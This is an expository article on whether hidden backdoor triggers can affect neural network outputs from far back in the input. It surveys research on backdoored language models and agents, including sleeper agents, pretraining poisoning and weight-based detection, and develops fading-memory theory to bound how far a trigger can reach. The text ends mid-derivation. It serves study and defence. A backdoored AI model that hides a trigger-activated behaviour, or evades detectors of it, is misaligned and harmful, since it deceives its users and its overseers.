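# Fading memory and hidden triggers: how far back recurrent models and transformers can keep one

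## Triggers, recurrent state and attention

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a trained model that stays off until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On all other inputs the model does what its owner expects, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. An attacker usually plants it by tampering with the training data or the training process. The models at risk range from image classifiers to language models that run commands on people's computers.

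*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a simple backdoor in a language model that answers questions about capital cities. Users often add their own guess, and a clean model gives the right capital whatever the guess. Khilar trained backdoored versions to agree with the guess, right or wrong, when a certain short phrase comes before the question. A model with a working backdoor follows a wrong guess nearly every time the phrase is present, but the backdoored models still got about 88 per cent of test questions right without it.

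The trigger there is one sentence away from the answer. If it came ten thousand words earlier, whether the model could still act on it would depend on how the model retains information from earlier text. In 1985, Stephen Boyd and Leon Chua gave a precise definition of fading memory, a property of systems whose outputs depend less and less on the remote past. If a neural network has this property, a trigger should affect its output only over a limited distance.

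### Triggers that have gone by the time they matter

In early work on backdoored image classifiers, the trigger had to be in view. A classifier could misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, for example, but only while a sticker was on it. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) built an agent that needs to see its trigger only once. The agent crosses a grid full of holes, seeing only the three-by-three block of cells around it, and is supposed to reach the top right corner. If a coloured patch comes into view for a single step, the agent heads for the top left corner instead and keeps going there after the patch disappears. On 19 by 19 grids with 19 holes, it reached the attacker's corner in 99.4 per cent of trials with the patch, and the proper corner in 96.2 per cent of trials without it. Crossing such a grid takes a few dozen moves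 at most if the agent doesn't wander, so the result shows memory over tens of steps and is little evidence about memory over thousands.

The change in behaviour may also be delayed. Yang and colleagues compare the trigger to a virus with an incubation period, since an agent might behave normally until it faces a critical decision. They raise this as a possibility but did not demonstrate it.

Triggers in text can be separated from their effects in the same way. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) put a backdoor into a classifier of film reviews, which then labelled a negative review positive if it contained a certain sentence anywhere. The attack worked about 95 per cent of the time on reviews of fewer than 500 words. Their network read each review from both ends, so a sentence near the start was close to the end of the backward reading.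 The network therefore had to retain the trigger over at most about half the length of the review, rather than its full length.

Some triggers are spread over time. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a trigger that is a pattern across a sequence of observations, with an effect that lasts for as long as the attacker chooses. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger whose parts are scattered over several turns of a conversation, and the backdoor activates only once all of them have appeared. A model with such a backdoor has to remember the early parts of the trigger before there is any visible effect.

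### What the weights keep and what the state keeps

Two kinds of memory are easy to confuse here. The backdoor itself, the rule "if this pattern, then that behaviour", is stored in the weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. It can therefore last indefinitely, however much ordinary input the model processes.

Further training does change them, but it often fails to remove a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted one during the first stage of training a four-billion-parameter model, then gave the model three rounds of clean training. They allowed the model 32 attempts at each triggered prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command. The success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first clean round and 92.7 per cent after the last. Another type of trigger still worked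 on 10.5 per cent of prompts after the last round. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the earlier "sleeper agents" experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which several kinds of safety training did not reliably remove a conditional behaviour.

Khilar's main result is more direct evidence that the backdoor is in the weights. A statistic computed from the weights alone, without running the model, ranked one of the trigger's tokens (the word pieces a language model reads) first in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it. The statistic also detects a trace of the backdoor rather than its mechanism, since the attack still worked 97 per cent of the time after every scanned weight was restored to its original value.

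The weights cannot record that the trigger *has appeared*, because that happens while the model is running. The model has to carry this information in the values it computes from its input. Yang and colleagues saw this in their agent. After the patch appeared, some of the network's internal values jumped and then returned, others did not react, and a few changed and stayed changed. They saw lasting changes only in the backdoored agent. The weights stayed the same throughout, but when they overwrote some of those values by hand, the agent switched corners and still avoided holes as well as before.

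*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) formalizes the point for agents whose trigger is a sequence of an opponent's moves. It divides the system's possible states into those where the trigger condition is active and those where it isn't. An agent with a record of which group the current state is in can act on the trigger without consulting the history.

Fading memory concerns only this running record. A model whose memory fades completely within a hundred steps can still hold a backdoor in its weights for years, but the backdoor can act only if the trigger has appeared again within the last hundred steps.

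Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanWorld*, come close to a direct comparison. They put backdoors into three agents that control simulated robots. DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer carry a recurrent state that they update at every step, while TD-MPC2 plans from a short window of recent observations. The trigger was an object that stayed in the scene for about 16 per cent of an episode. Huang and colleagues measured error as the distance between each agent's actions and the attacker's chosen action, so zero is a perfect match. On one set of control tasks, R2-Dreamer's error was 0.026 with the object in view and 0.033 afterwards. TD-MPC2's error rose from 0.217 to 0.866, close to the 0.880 of a clean TD-MPC2, so the trigger had almost no effect once the object was gone. The backdoor in TD-MPC2 was still intact. In a test on a single task, keeping the object in view for the whole episode reduced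 that agent's score by 99.8 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent when the object appeared briefly in mid-episode.

The comparison is imperfect because Huang and colleagues deliberately trained for persistence, and did so over a longer stretch in the recurrent agents than in TD-MPC2. When they left that part of the training out of DreamerV3, its error after the trigger rose from 0.008 to 0.80 on one task. So a recurrent state makes a lasting effect possible, but whether one occurs depends on training.

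### How each kind of model carries its past

A recurrent model reads its input one step at a time. In the general form that Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, set out for a single layer, each step combines the new input with what the layer kept from the step before. Leaving out the layers, this is

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $y_t$ is the output, and $h_t$ is the state, a fixed-length list of numbers. The weights determine the functions $f$ and $g$. Suppose the trigger arrives at step $s$. It can affect a later output $y_t$ only through $h_s$, and its effect on $h_s$ must survive $t-s$ further applications of $f$, each of which mixes in a new input. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, an essay from one of the groups behind the recurrent model Mamba, describes this as the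 defining feature of recurrent models, which can access what they have read only through the state.

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, keeps a separate record of every token. From each token it computes three vectors: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The keys and values go into a store, the key-value cache, which gains one row per token:

$$K_t = \begin{pmatrix} K_{t-1} \\ k_t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V_t = \begin{pmatrix} V_{t-1} \\ v_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

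To use the store, the model compares the current query with every key. Each comparison gives a raw score, the logit:

$$\ell_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax function then turns the logits into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one, and the result is the average of the values under those weights:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{e^{\ell_{t,j}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} e^{\ell_{t,i}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j.$$

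With three tokens whose logits are 3, 0 and 0, for example, the attention weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. A full model does this many times over, in parallel "heads" and in successive layers with other processing in between. (People also use "logit" for the scores from which a model computes its output probabilities. The idea is the same.)

These formulas do not include a token's age. Position can affect the scores, because transformers add information about position to the tokens before computing queries and keys, but nothing forces an old token to score lower than a new one. Theorists sometimes study a simplified version, hard attention, in which the highest-scoring position gets all the weight. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, notes that trained models often come close to this. With softmax, though, every token gets some weight,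 so the token that matters never gets all of it.

Oren and colleagues fairly describe a transformer as a recurrent model with a state of unlimited size, which means it doesn't have to discard old information to make room for new. However, the memory and computation it needs for each new token grow with the length of the input, as Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) point out in *Repeat After Me*. Some systems therefore discard old rows of the cache. Oren and colleagues found that on two of their four tasks a model did about as well with an eighth to a quarter of its cache, so a transformer in use may have a shorter memory than the formulas allow. Many recent models also combine recurrent and attention layers, and Goomba Lab reports that the best ratio is somewhere between three and ten recurrent layers for each attention layer.

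### Distance, gap and horizon

How far back a trigger can be depends on what counts as still having an effect. To measure the effect of a trigger at step $s$, we can run the model on two inputs and compare the outputs at a later step $t$. The inputs are identical except that one contains the trigger at step $s$ and the other has something harmless in its place.

The **trigger distance** is $\tau = t - s$, the number of input steps between the trigger and the output it is meant to change. If a trigger lasts several steps or comes in parts, it makes sense to count from its last step. If the patch in the grid world appears at step 12 and the output is the agent's move at step 30, the trigger distance is 18.

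The **output gap**, $\Delta = \lVert y_t - y'_t \rVert$, is the size of the difference between the output with the trigger, $y_t$, and the output without it, $y'_t$.

The **horizon** $H(\varepsilon)$ is the largest trigger distance at which the output gap can reach a given size $\varepsilon$ when the rest of the input is chosen to make the gap as large as possible. If the gap can reach $\varepsilon$ at arbitrarily large distances, the horizon is infinite.

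The definition has to include the size $\varepsilon$, because without it two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a trigger has been forgotten. Say a model gives the harmful answer with probability 0.9 after the trigger and 0.1 without it, a gap of 0.8. Much later in the input, the probabilities might be 0.51 and 0.49, a gap of 0.02. The trigger still decides the outcome if the system always picks the likelier answer, but it hardly matters if the system samples from the probabilities.

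### The first-symbol test

The simplest form of the question is FIRST, a task from *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022). The input is a string of 0s and 1s of any length, and the model must say whether the first symbol is a 1. The other symbols don't affect the answer. In a string of $n$ symbols, the trigger is therefore $n-1$ steps before the last symbol, the greatest distance possible.

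The task removes nearly every difficulty except remembering the first symbol. Chiang and Cholak compare it with PARITY, the task of saying whether a string has an odd number of 1s, where every symbol matters and the model has to keep a running tally. In the first-symbol task, the model has to keep only a single bit and has nothing to work out. A machine with a handful of states can do this perfectly by reading the first symbol and ignoring the rest, so if a model fails, the reason is not a lack of storage space.

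The test is easier than a real backdoor in one way, because the position of the important symbol is known in advance, while a trigger may appear anywhere. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it.

The two designs suggest two claims to test. The first is that recurrent models must forget triggers, because new input keeps altering a state of fixed size, so the horizon should be finite. The second is that transformers need not forget them, because the trigger's key and value stay unaltered in the cache and a query can reach them from any distance. Goomba Lab's essay leans almost the opposite way. It compares a transformer to a database, with a hard limit once the cache is full, and a recurrent model to a brain, which could in principle keep an endless but fuzzy memory.

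There are reasons to doubt both claims. A recurrent state of hundreds or thousands of numbers has ample room for one bit, and the agent in the grid world kept that bit for the rest of its walk. In a transformer, a row in the cache affects the output only as far as its attention weight allows, and attention is divided among all the tokens in the context.

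## What fading memory means

Whether recurrent models must forget triggers depends on what counts as forgetting. Boyd and Chua (1985) defined it exactly in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, a paper on circuit theory. Engineers wanted to replace complicated nonlinear devices with simple formulas called Volterra series, which are roughly polynomials in the past inputs. Earlier theorems guaranteed a good match only over a limited stretch of time. To guarantee one for all time, Boyd and Chua had to assume that the device forgets.

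The assumption was old. They quote Vito Volterra, who thought it "extremely natural" to suppose that an input's influence fades over time, and Norbert Wiener, who wrote of networks whose output is "asymptotically independent of the remote past input". They remark that Volterra's version is not clear enough to be a real definition.

### The definition

An operator $N$ takes a whole input sequence $u$ and returns a whole output sequence $Nu$. Nothing is assumed about the mechanism inside. Time runs over all the integers, so every input has an infinite past. (For a model that starts reading at a definite step, we can fill the earlier steps with a blank symbol.)

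The operator has to be causal, meaning its output at any step depends only on inputs up to that step. It also has to be time-invariant, meaning that delaying the input by five steps delays the same output by five steps. Time-invariance lets us state everything for the output at step 0.

Now choose an input set $K$, the collection of sequences for which we want to assert the property. Boyd and Chua say that $N$ has fading memory on $K$ if there is a weighting sequence $w(0), w(1), w(2), \dots$ of positive numbers, none greater than 1, that decreases to zero and has the following property. For every $u$ in $K$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that, for every $v$ in $K$,

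$$\sup_{k \ge 0}\; w(k)\,\lvert u(-k) - v(-k)\rvert < \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lvert (Nu)(0) - (Nv)(0)\rvert < \varepsilon .$$

The left side measures how far apart two pasts are. It multiplies the difference between them $k$ steps ago by $w(k)$ and takes the largest result over all $k$ (the supremum, or sup). With $w(k) = 0.9^k$, a difference of 1 fifty steps ago counts as only about 0.005. The whole condition means that if two pasts are close enough by this measure, their present outputs are within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

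Fading memory is ordinary continuity with a different way of measuring distance. Because the weights fall to zero, two pasts can differ completely at remote steps and still count as close. If every weight were 1, they would have to be close at every step, however remote. When the inputs are vectors, as tokens are inside a language model, the length of the difference replaces the absolute value.

A leaky sum shows the definition at work. Let $y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + x_t$, so that an input from $k$ steps ago contributes $0.5^k$ times its value. Take $w(k) = 0.9^k$ and suppose the weighted distance between two inputs is below $\delta$. Then they differ by less than $\delta/0.9^k$ at $k$ steps ago, and the outputs differ by less than

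$$\delta \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^k = 2.25\,\delta .$$

Choosing $\delta = \varepsilon/2.25$ satisfies the definition.

### The peak-hold operator

Boyd and Chua's example of an operator without fading memory is the peak-hold operator, which outputs the largest input it has received so far:

$$(N_{\text{pk}}u)(t) = \sup_{s \le t} u(s).$$

The running maximum is continuous in the ordinary sense. If two inputs never differ by more than 0.01, their running maxima can't differ by more than 0.01 either. But an input that is always 0 gives an output of 0 now, while one that is 0 except for a single 1 at $n$ steps ago gives an output of 1. The weighted distance between these inputs is $w(n)$, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a large $n$. So no weighting sequence works, because however small $\delta$ is, some inputs within $\delta$ of each other have outputs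 that differ by 1.

Peak-hold models a perfect trigger detector. Suppose an earlier stage of a network outputs 1 when it detects the trigger and 0 otherwise. Peak-hold then outputs 0 until the trigger appears and 1 forever after. Hard attention does something very similar. Like peak-hold, an operator that passes the first-symbol test at every length lacks fading memory, because changing one symbol arbitrarily far back changes its output.

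Boyd and Chua also show that no operator with fading memory can closely approximate peak-hold. After a single pulse, any operator with fading memory must eventually return to the constant output it had before the pulse, whereas peak-hold goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. Any constant is at least 0.5 away from 0 or from 1, so the approximation is badly wrong either before the pulse or long after it.

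### What follows from fading memory

For discrete time, their main theorem says that an operator with fading memory is nearly a function of a finite window. Take all inputs whose values stay within some fixed bound, and suppose $N$ has fading memory on that set. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a number $M$ and a polynomial $p$ in $M$ variables such that

$$\bigl\lvert (Nu)(t) - p\bigl(u(t), u(t-1), \dots, u(t-M+1)\bigr) \bigr\rvert \le \varepsilon$$

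for every input in the set and at every step $t$. The error bound covers the worst case, so it holds even for an input that an attacker has chosen.

The proof depends on compactness, a property that lets a finite number of measurements stand in for an infinite number. As a pulse is moved further into the past, the input converges to zero in the weighted distance. It doesn't converge in the ordinary distance, because it stays a full pulse away from the zero input. The same thing happens throughout the set of bounded inputs, so the set is compact in the weighted distance but not in the ordinary one. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem then implies that a polynomial in finitely many past inputs can approximate the operator as closely as we like.

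Two inputs that agree on the last $M$ steps therefore give outputs within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, which bounds the trigger distance. The theorem doesn't specify how large $M$ is, though, and Boyd and Chua knew of no general procedure for finding the approximation from input and output measurements alone.

A second theorem, which Boyd and Chua prove in continuous time, concerns the state of a recurrent system. Fading memory is a property of the map from inputs to outputs, so two devices with different internals can both have it. Suppose we take the state itself as the output, and this input-to-state map has fading memory on $K$. Suppose also that $K$ is closed under concatenation, meaning that a stretch of one allowed input followed by another is still an allowed input. Then if we start the system from any two states that inputs in $K$ can reach, and feed it the same input each time,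 the two states converge.

Each starting state is the result of some earlier input, so starting from two different states is equivalent to receiving different inputs up to some moment and identical inputs afterwards. As the model reads more, the difference between those inputs recedes into the past. For a backdoored model, one state comes from reading the trigger and the other from reading something harmless. If the theorem applies, the two states converge.

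A model might keep a permanent record of the trigger in a part of its state that never affects the output. Its input-to-output map could still have fading memory, but its input-to-state map would not, and the theorem would not apply to that part of the state.

### Which inputs, how fast, and how much of the past

Whether a model has fading memory depends on which inputs are considered. Peak-hold lacks it on the set of all sequences of 0s and 1s, but has it trivially on the set containing only the all-zero sequence, because there is no other input to compare. A trigger detector has perfect fading memory on any input set that leaves out the trigger, because its output there is always 0. So tests on ordinary text could show that a backdoored model forgets everything quickly, and that result would be correct for ordinary text.

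The size of the inputs can also make the difference. Boyd and Chua mention a simple sufficient condition: if a system has a well-behaved resting state, to which it returns at an exponential rate after a slight disturbance, then it has fading memory for small enough inputs. Large inputs may be another matter. Consider the one-number recurrent network

$$s_t = \tanh(2s_{t-1} + x_t).$$

With no input, the network has two stable resting values, about $+0.96$ and $-0.96$. If it starts at the upper one and every input lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the state stays above 0.8, and each step shrinks the distance between any two such states by more than a quarter. The network therefore has fading memory on those inputs. But a single input of $-3$ knocks the state down to about $-0.8$, and if the inputs are small again afterwards, it never returns to the upper value. The network therefore doesn't have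 fading memory on an input set that also includes this pulse. Boyd and Chua (1985) say in the abstract of a companion paper, *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits*, that circuits with fading memory are a very wide class but exclude those with "truly nonlinear behavior". A circuit that an input can switch between two resting states is outside the class.

Such cases still matter despite a recent theorem on fading memory. *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) studies fading memory one input at a time and proves that a recurrent system with a compact state space has it at "generic" inputs under mild conditions. The exceptions form a set that is negligible in a topological sense, which isn't the same as having low probability. For peak-hold, generic infinite sequences of 0s and 1s contain a 1 infinitely often in the remote past, so the detector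 has always been on and one more trigger makes no difference. An attacker needs an input that contains the trigger once, and that input is among the exceptions.

The definition also doesn't specify how fast an operator must forget. For inputs within a fixed bound, the weighting sequence doesn't measure the rate of forgetting. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2019), in *Differentiable reservoir computing*, explain that on such inputs an operator with fading memory for one weighting sequence has it for every other. The leaky sum above halves the weight of past inputs at each step, yet with a much smaller $\delta$ it also satisfies the definition for $w(k) = 0.1^k$, which falls much faster.

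To see how slow the forgetting can be, take

$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{x_{t-k}}{(k+1)^2}.$$

Boyd and Chua prove that a weighted sum of past inputs has fading memory if the absolute values of its coefficients have a finite sum, as they do here. An input from a thousand steps ago still has a coefficient of about one in a million, compared with about $10^{-301}$ in the leaky sum. Both systems have fading memory, but a very sensitive reader could recover the old input only from the first. Any numerical limit on trigger distance therefore requires an assumption about how fast memory fades, in addition to fading memory itself.

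Finally, the definition of fading memory allows the *whole* remote past to change at once. In the slow system just described, changing one input a thousand steps ago by 1 moves the output by a millionth, but changing every input from there back by 1 moves it by a thousandth. An operator can even lack fading memory when no single input affects its output. Boyd and Chua describe one whose output is a kind of limit of the input as we go back towards the infinite past. Changing any one input, or any million of them, leaves the limit the same, but changing every input before some distant step from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1.

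They add that engineers are unlikely to encounter such an operator. A more familiar, similar operator is the plain average of everything read so far. Changing one token among a million moves the average by only a millionth of that change, but the remote past as a whole determines nearly all of the average.

If a model has fading memory on an input set that includes the trigger, the trigger's effect must die away. But a model without fading memory may still be unable to retain a trigger, because a trigger changes only a few tokens and a lasting effect may require changing thousands.

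### Related properties

Much of the later theory comes from reservoir computing, a method that usually leaves the recurrent part of a network at its random initial values and trains only the final readout. Researchers in that field have often treated fading memory as interchangeable with several other properties. Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Echoes of the Past*, call this a "folklore belief" and work out which properties imply which others.

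A recurrent system has the *echo state property* if each input sequence, with its infinite past, is compatible with exactly one sequence of states. Peak-hold lacks this property when written as the recurrent system $s_t = \max(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, with states between 0 and 1. If the input has always been 0, the state could have been 0 all along, or 0.3, or 1. In their paper on stochastic dynamics, Ortega and Rossmannek prove that the echo state property implies fading memory when the state space is compact, which for a list of numbers means closed and bounded. So if a recurrent model with a continuous update and a compact state space lacks fading memory, some input must be compatible with more than one sequence of states.

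Without a bounded state, the implication can fail. The leaky sum has the echo state property even if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. But an input of $2^k$ at $k$ steps ago shifts its present output by 1, however large $k$ is, so two input sequences can agree for any number of recent steps and still give different outputs. The leaky sum therefore lacks a stricter form of fading memory, in which only the recent past counts. It still has fading memory in Boyd and Chua's sense, because their weighted distance takes into account the size of the old difference. This problem doesn't arise for language models, because their tokens come from a fixed vocabulary.

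*Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025) points out that fading memory doesn't guarantee the echo state property either. For example, the leaky sum could keep a second number in its state, copy it unchanged from step to step, and add it to the output. For any fixed starting value of that number, the influence of past inputs would still fade, but the influence of the starting value itself never would. No input can change the number, so a trigger in the text couldn't use it, but someone able to edit the state directly could.

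*Input forgetting* is the property closest to what we want to know about triggers. Give a system two different pasts, $u$ and $v$, and then the same continuation $z$. The system forgets its input if the difference between its outputs tends to zero as the continuation gets longer. Grigoryeva and Ortega prove that fading memory on bounded inputs implies a strong form of this. If all inputs stay within a bound $B$, then after $t$ shared steps

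$$\bigl\lVert N(u,z)_t - N(v,z)_t \bigr\rVert \le \omega\bigl(2B\,D^t\bigr).$$

Here $D < 1$ is the factor by which the chosen weights shrink at each step. The two pasts can differ by at most $2B$, and $t$ shared steps scale that difference by $D^t$. The function $\omega$ gives the largest possible output difference at a given weighted distance, and it goes to zero as the distance does. The right side doesn't depend on the pasts or the continuation, so the same bound on forgetting holds for all of them. The bound need not decay exponentially, despite the $D^t$, because $\omega$ can go to zero arbitrarily slowly.

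That uniformity is the difference between the two properties. For example, a detector could switch on when a burst of 1s ends and stay on for as many steps as the burst lasted, unless a new burst begins. If every burst is finite, the detector forgets its input, because its outputs for any two pasts with the same continuation eventually agree. But it lacks fading memory. For every $n$, the all-zero input and an input containing a burst of length $n$ that ended $n$ steps ago agree over the last $n$ steps, yet the detector is off for the first and on for the second. An attacker could make the effect last as long as desired by using a longer trigger.

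Input forgetting doesn't guarantee the echo state property either. In *Echoes of the Past*, Ortega and Rossmannek join the ends of the interval from 0 to 1 to make a circle, and square the state at every step. Every starting point converges to 0. But a state of 0.999999, which is right next to 0 on the circle, has travelled about halfway round after twenty steps and needs a few more to approach 0 again. Starting points closer to 1 take longer, with no upper limit. Squaring is also reversible on this circle, so every state has a possible infinite history and the echo state property fails.

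Ortega and Rossmannek (2024), in *Fading memory and the convolution theorem*, consider a "minimal" kind of fading memory, which requires only that the output barely changes when we replace everything before some sufficiently distant step with zeros. How distant that step must be may depend on the input. They note that neither this property nor input forgetting implies the other. Peak-hold on inputs of 0s and 1s has minimal fading memory, because if the input contains a 1, we can replace only the steps before it. So a perfect trigger detector can have "fading memory" in this weaker sense.

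*Exponential stability* means that a system returns to a resting state, or that two of its trajectories approach each other, at least as fast as some exponential curve. The slow sum with coefficients $1/(k+1)^2$ has fading memory without any exponential rate. Conversely, both resting values of the tanh network are exponentially stable, yet one pulse of $-3$ can move it permanently from one to the other. Stability of a resting state covers only small disturbances near it, and an attacker can use larger ones.

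Finally, fading memory is distinct from *vanishing gradients*, a well-known difficulty in training recurrent networks. Training adjusts the weights using derivatives, which measure how much the output would change if an earlier value changed very slightly. In many recurrent networks these derivatives shrink exponentially with distance, so training gets almost no signal about long-range connections. This doesn't by itself show that the network can't remember.

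The tanh network is a counterexample. Near either resting value, each step multiplies a tiny change in the state by about 0.17. After ten steps the factor is less than two in a hundred million, so the gradient has vanished for practical purposes. The state still records indefinitely whether the pulse of $-3$ occurred. The strong pull towards each resting value makes the gradient vanish, and it also protects the record by wiping out small disturbances.

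Fading memory without vanishing gradients is possible too, though the example is contrived:

$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 2^{-k} \sin\bigl(4^k x_{t-k}\bigr).$$

Changing an input from ten steps ago can't move this output by more than about 0.002, because the sine stays between $-1$ and 1. But the sine oscillates so rapidly that the output's derivative with respect to that input, at zero, is 1,024, and it doubles with every further step back. Gradients describe the response to infinitesimal changes, so they matter for what training can easily find. Fading memory concerns finite changes, such as replacing a harmless phrase with a trigger.

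## From fading memory to a bound on trigger distance

The argument that a trigger must eventually lose its effect has three premises:

1. The model has fading memory on an input set $K$, the set of all inputs within some fixed bound.
2. $K$ contains both histories, the one with the trigger and the one with something harmless in its place, along with whatever follows them.
3. The hidden behaviour needs an output gap of at least $\varepsilon$.

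It follows that the horizon $H(\varepsilon)$ is finite. By Boyd and Chua's approximation theorem, there is a window length $M$ and a function $p$ of the last $M$ inputs that stays within less than $\varepsilon/2$ of the model's output. Suppose the trigger distance is $M$ or more. The last $M$ inputs are then the same in both histories, so $p$ has the same value $P$ for both, and

$$\lvert y_t - y'_t\rvert \;\le\; \lvert y_t - P\rvert + \lvert P - y'_t\rvert \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \;=\; \varepsilon .$$

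The gap is too small for the hidden behaviour, so the horizon is at most $M-1$.

The proof works if $p$ is any function of the last $M$ inputs, not only a polynomial. For example, $p$ could be the model itself with all earlier inputs replaced by zeros. Hanson and Raginsky (2019) use this version in *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps by Temporal Convolutional Nets*. The engineer Irwin Sandberg called it "approximately finite memory".

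### Why one window serves every input

Boyd and Chua's definition lets $\delta$ depend on the input $u$, so on its own it gives a separate window length for each input. An attacker could then look for inputs with longer and longer windows. Compactness prevents this by bounding the window length across all inputs.

Suppose no single $M$ worked. Then for every $M$ there would be a pair of inputs that agree over the last $M$ steps but have outputs at least $\varepsilon$ apart. Because the set of bounded inputs is compact in the weighted distance, we can choose a sequence of these pairs, with $M$ growing, whose first members converge to some input in the set. The second members converge to the same input, since they agree with the first members over longer and longer stretches. Fading memory is continuity in this distance, so both outputs approach the output for the common limit. The gap between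 them therefore shrinks to zero, which contradicts its being at least $\varepsilon$ for every pair.

In *State-space fading memory*, Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026) get the same uniformity from the Heine–Cantor theorem, by which a continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous. They work in continuous time, where they also have to limit how fast the input can change, whereas in discrete time the bound on the input's size is enough.

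The first-symbol test shows what can go wrong without compactness. If we allow only finite strings that run up to the present, with blanks before the first symbol, then any input close enough to a given string in the weighted distance must match it all the way back to the blanks, so it has the same first symbol. An operator that passes the test therefore satisfies the definition at every finite string, with a smaller $\delta$ for longer strings, yet its horizon is infinite. The set of finite strings isn't compact, because longer and longer strings can converge to one with no beginning. If we add these limit strings to the set, the operator can't be continuous at them, so it no longer has fading memory.

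Hanson and Raginsky avoid the problem by requiring in their definition that one $\delta$ work for all inputs and all times.

### Why the theorem gives no number

The pure delay $y_t = x_{t-1{,}000{,}000}$ has fading memory on bounded inputs because its output depends on a finite window of inputs. It also reproduces a trigger at full strength a million steps later. The same is true of any finite delay, so knowing that a model has fading memory doesn't tell us whether a trigger on page 1 can affect page 300.

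Hanson and Raginsky get a number by combining the weights $w(k)$ with the output's sensitivity to weighted differences. If inputs never exceed $R$ in size, and a weighted distance of up to $\delta$ keeps the outputs within $\varepsilon$, then a window reaching back to the first $m$ with

$$w(m) \le \frac{\delta}{R}$$

is long enough to keep the output within about $\varepsilon$ of its true value.

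The computed window depends heavily on the choice of weights. For the leaky sum from the previous section, with $w(k) = 0.9^k$, $\delta = \varepsilon/2.25$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and inputs no larger than 1, the formula gives a window of 52 steps, but a direct calculation shows that 7 are enough. Bainier and colleagues point out that such weights give only an upper bound on the influence of the past, so the system may forget inputs sooner than the weights suggest. A long computed window is therefore not evidence that a trigger can last that long.

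### Horizons for linear filters

For a linear filter we can calculate the horizon exactly. Let

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 < a < 1,$$

and let the output be $h_t$ itself. Suppose the trigger raises one input by 1. At trigger distance $\tau$ the output gap is $a^\tau$, whatever the other inputs are, so it falls to $\varepsilon$ after

$$\tau = \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/a)}$$

steps. The table gives the result to the nearest step, along with the slower filter from the previous section, whose coefficients are $1/(k+1)^2$.

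| Filter | Steps until the gap falls to 0.01 | To 0.0001 | To 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.9$ | 44 | 87 | 131 |
| $a = 0.99$ | 458 | 916 | 1,375 |
| $a = 0.999$ | 4,603 | 9,206 | 13,809 |
| $1/(k+1)^2$ | 9 | 99 | 999 |

For a gap of 0.01, the number of steps is roughly $4.6/(1-a)$. Increasing the weight $a$ slightly, from 0.99 to 0.999, lets a trigger act from ten times as far away.

The power-law filter in the last row forgets faster than any of the others at first. But making the required gap a hundred times smaller multiplies its horizon by about ten, while adding only a fixed number of steps to the horizon of each exponential filter. At a required gap of $10^{-10}$, the filter with $a = 0.9$ has a horizon of 218 steps and the power-law filter has one of 99,999. So the rate of forgetting matters most when something downstream can detect very small differences.

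A longer trigger also has a longer reach. If it raises every input by 1 for a very long time, the gap $\tau$ steps after it ends is nearly $a^\tau/(1-a)$. For a gap of 0.01, the 44 steps become about 66 and the 4,603 become about 11,500. In the power-law filter, the 9 steps become about 99. A test that plants a single token could therefore underestimate how far a long passage can reach.

### Contractions

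Neural networks aren't linear, but some of them forget at least as fast as an exponential filter. A state update is a *contraction* if it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor $\rho < 1$, provided both receive the same input:

$$\lVert f(h, x) - f(h', x)\rVert \le \rho\,\lVert h - h'\rVert .$$

Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, proved that recurrent networks with small weights and a squashing function such as tanh have this property. They also proved that a definite memory machine, whose output depends only on the last $L$ symbols for some fixed $L$, can approximate any contractive network as closely as we like on inputs of any length.

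The derivation in Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, gives the horizon directly. Let $S$ be the greatest distance between any two states the network can be in. Just after the trigger, the triggered and clean states are at most $S$ apart. From then on both receive the same inputs, so after $\tau$ steps they are at most $\rho^\tau S$ apart. Finally, let $G$ be the gain of the readout, the function that turns the state into an output. This means that a difference in the state can produce at most $G$ times as large a difference in the output. Then

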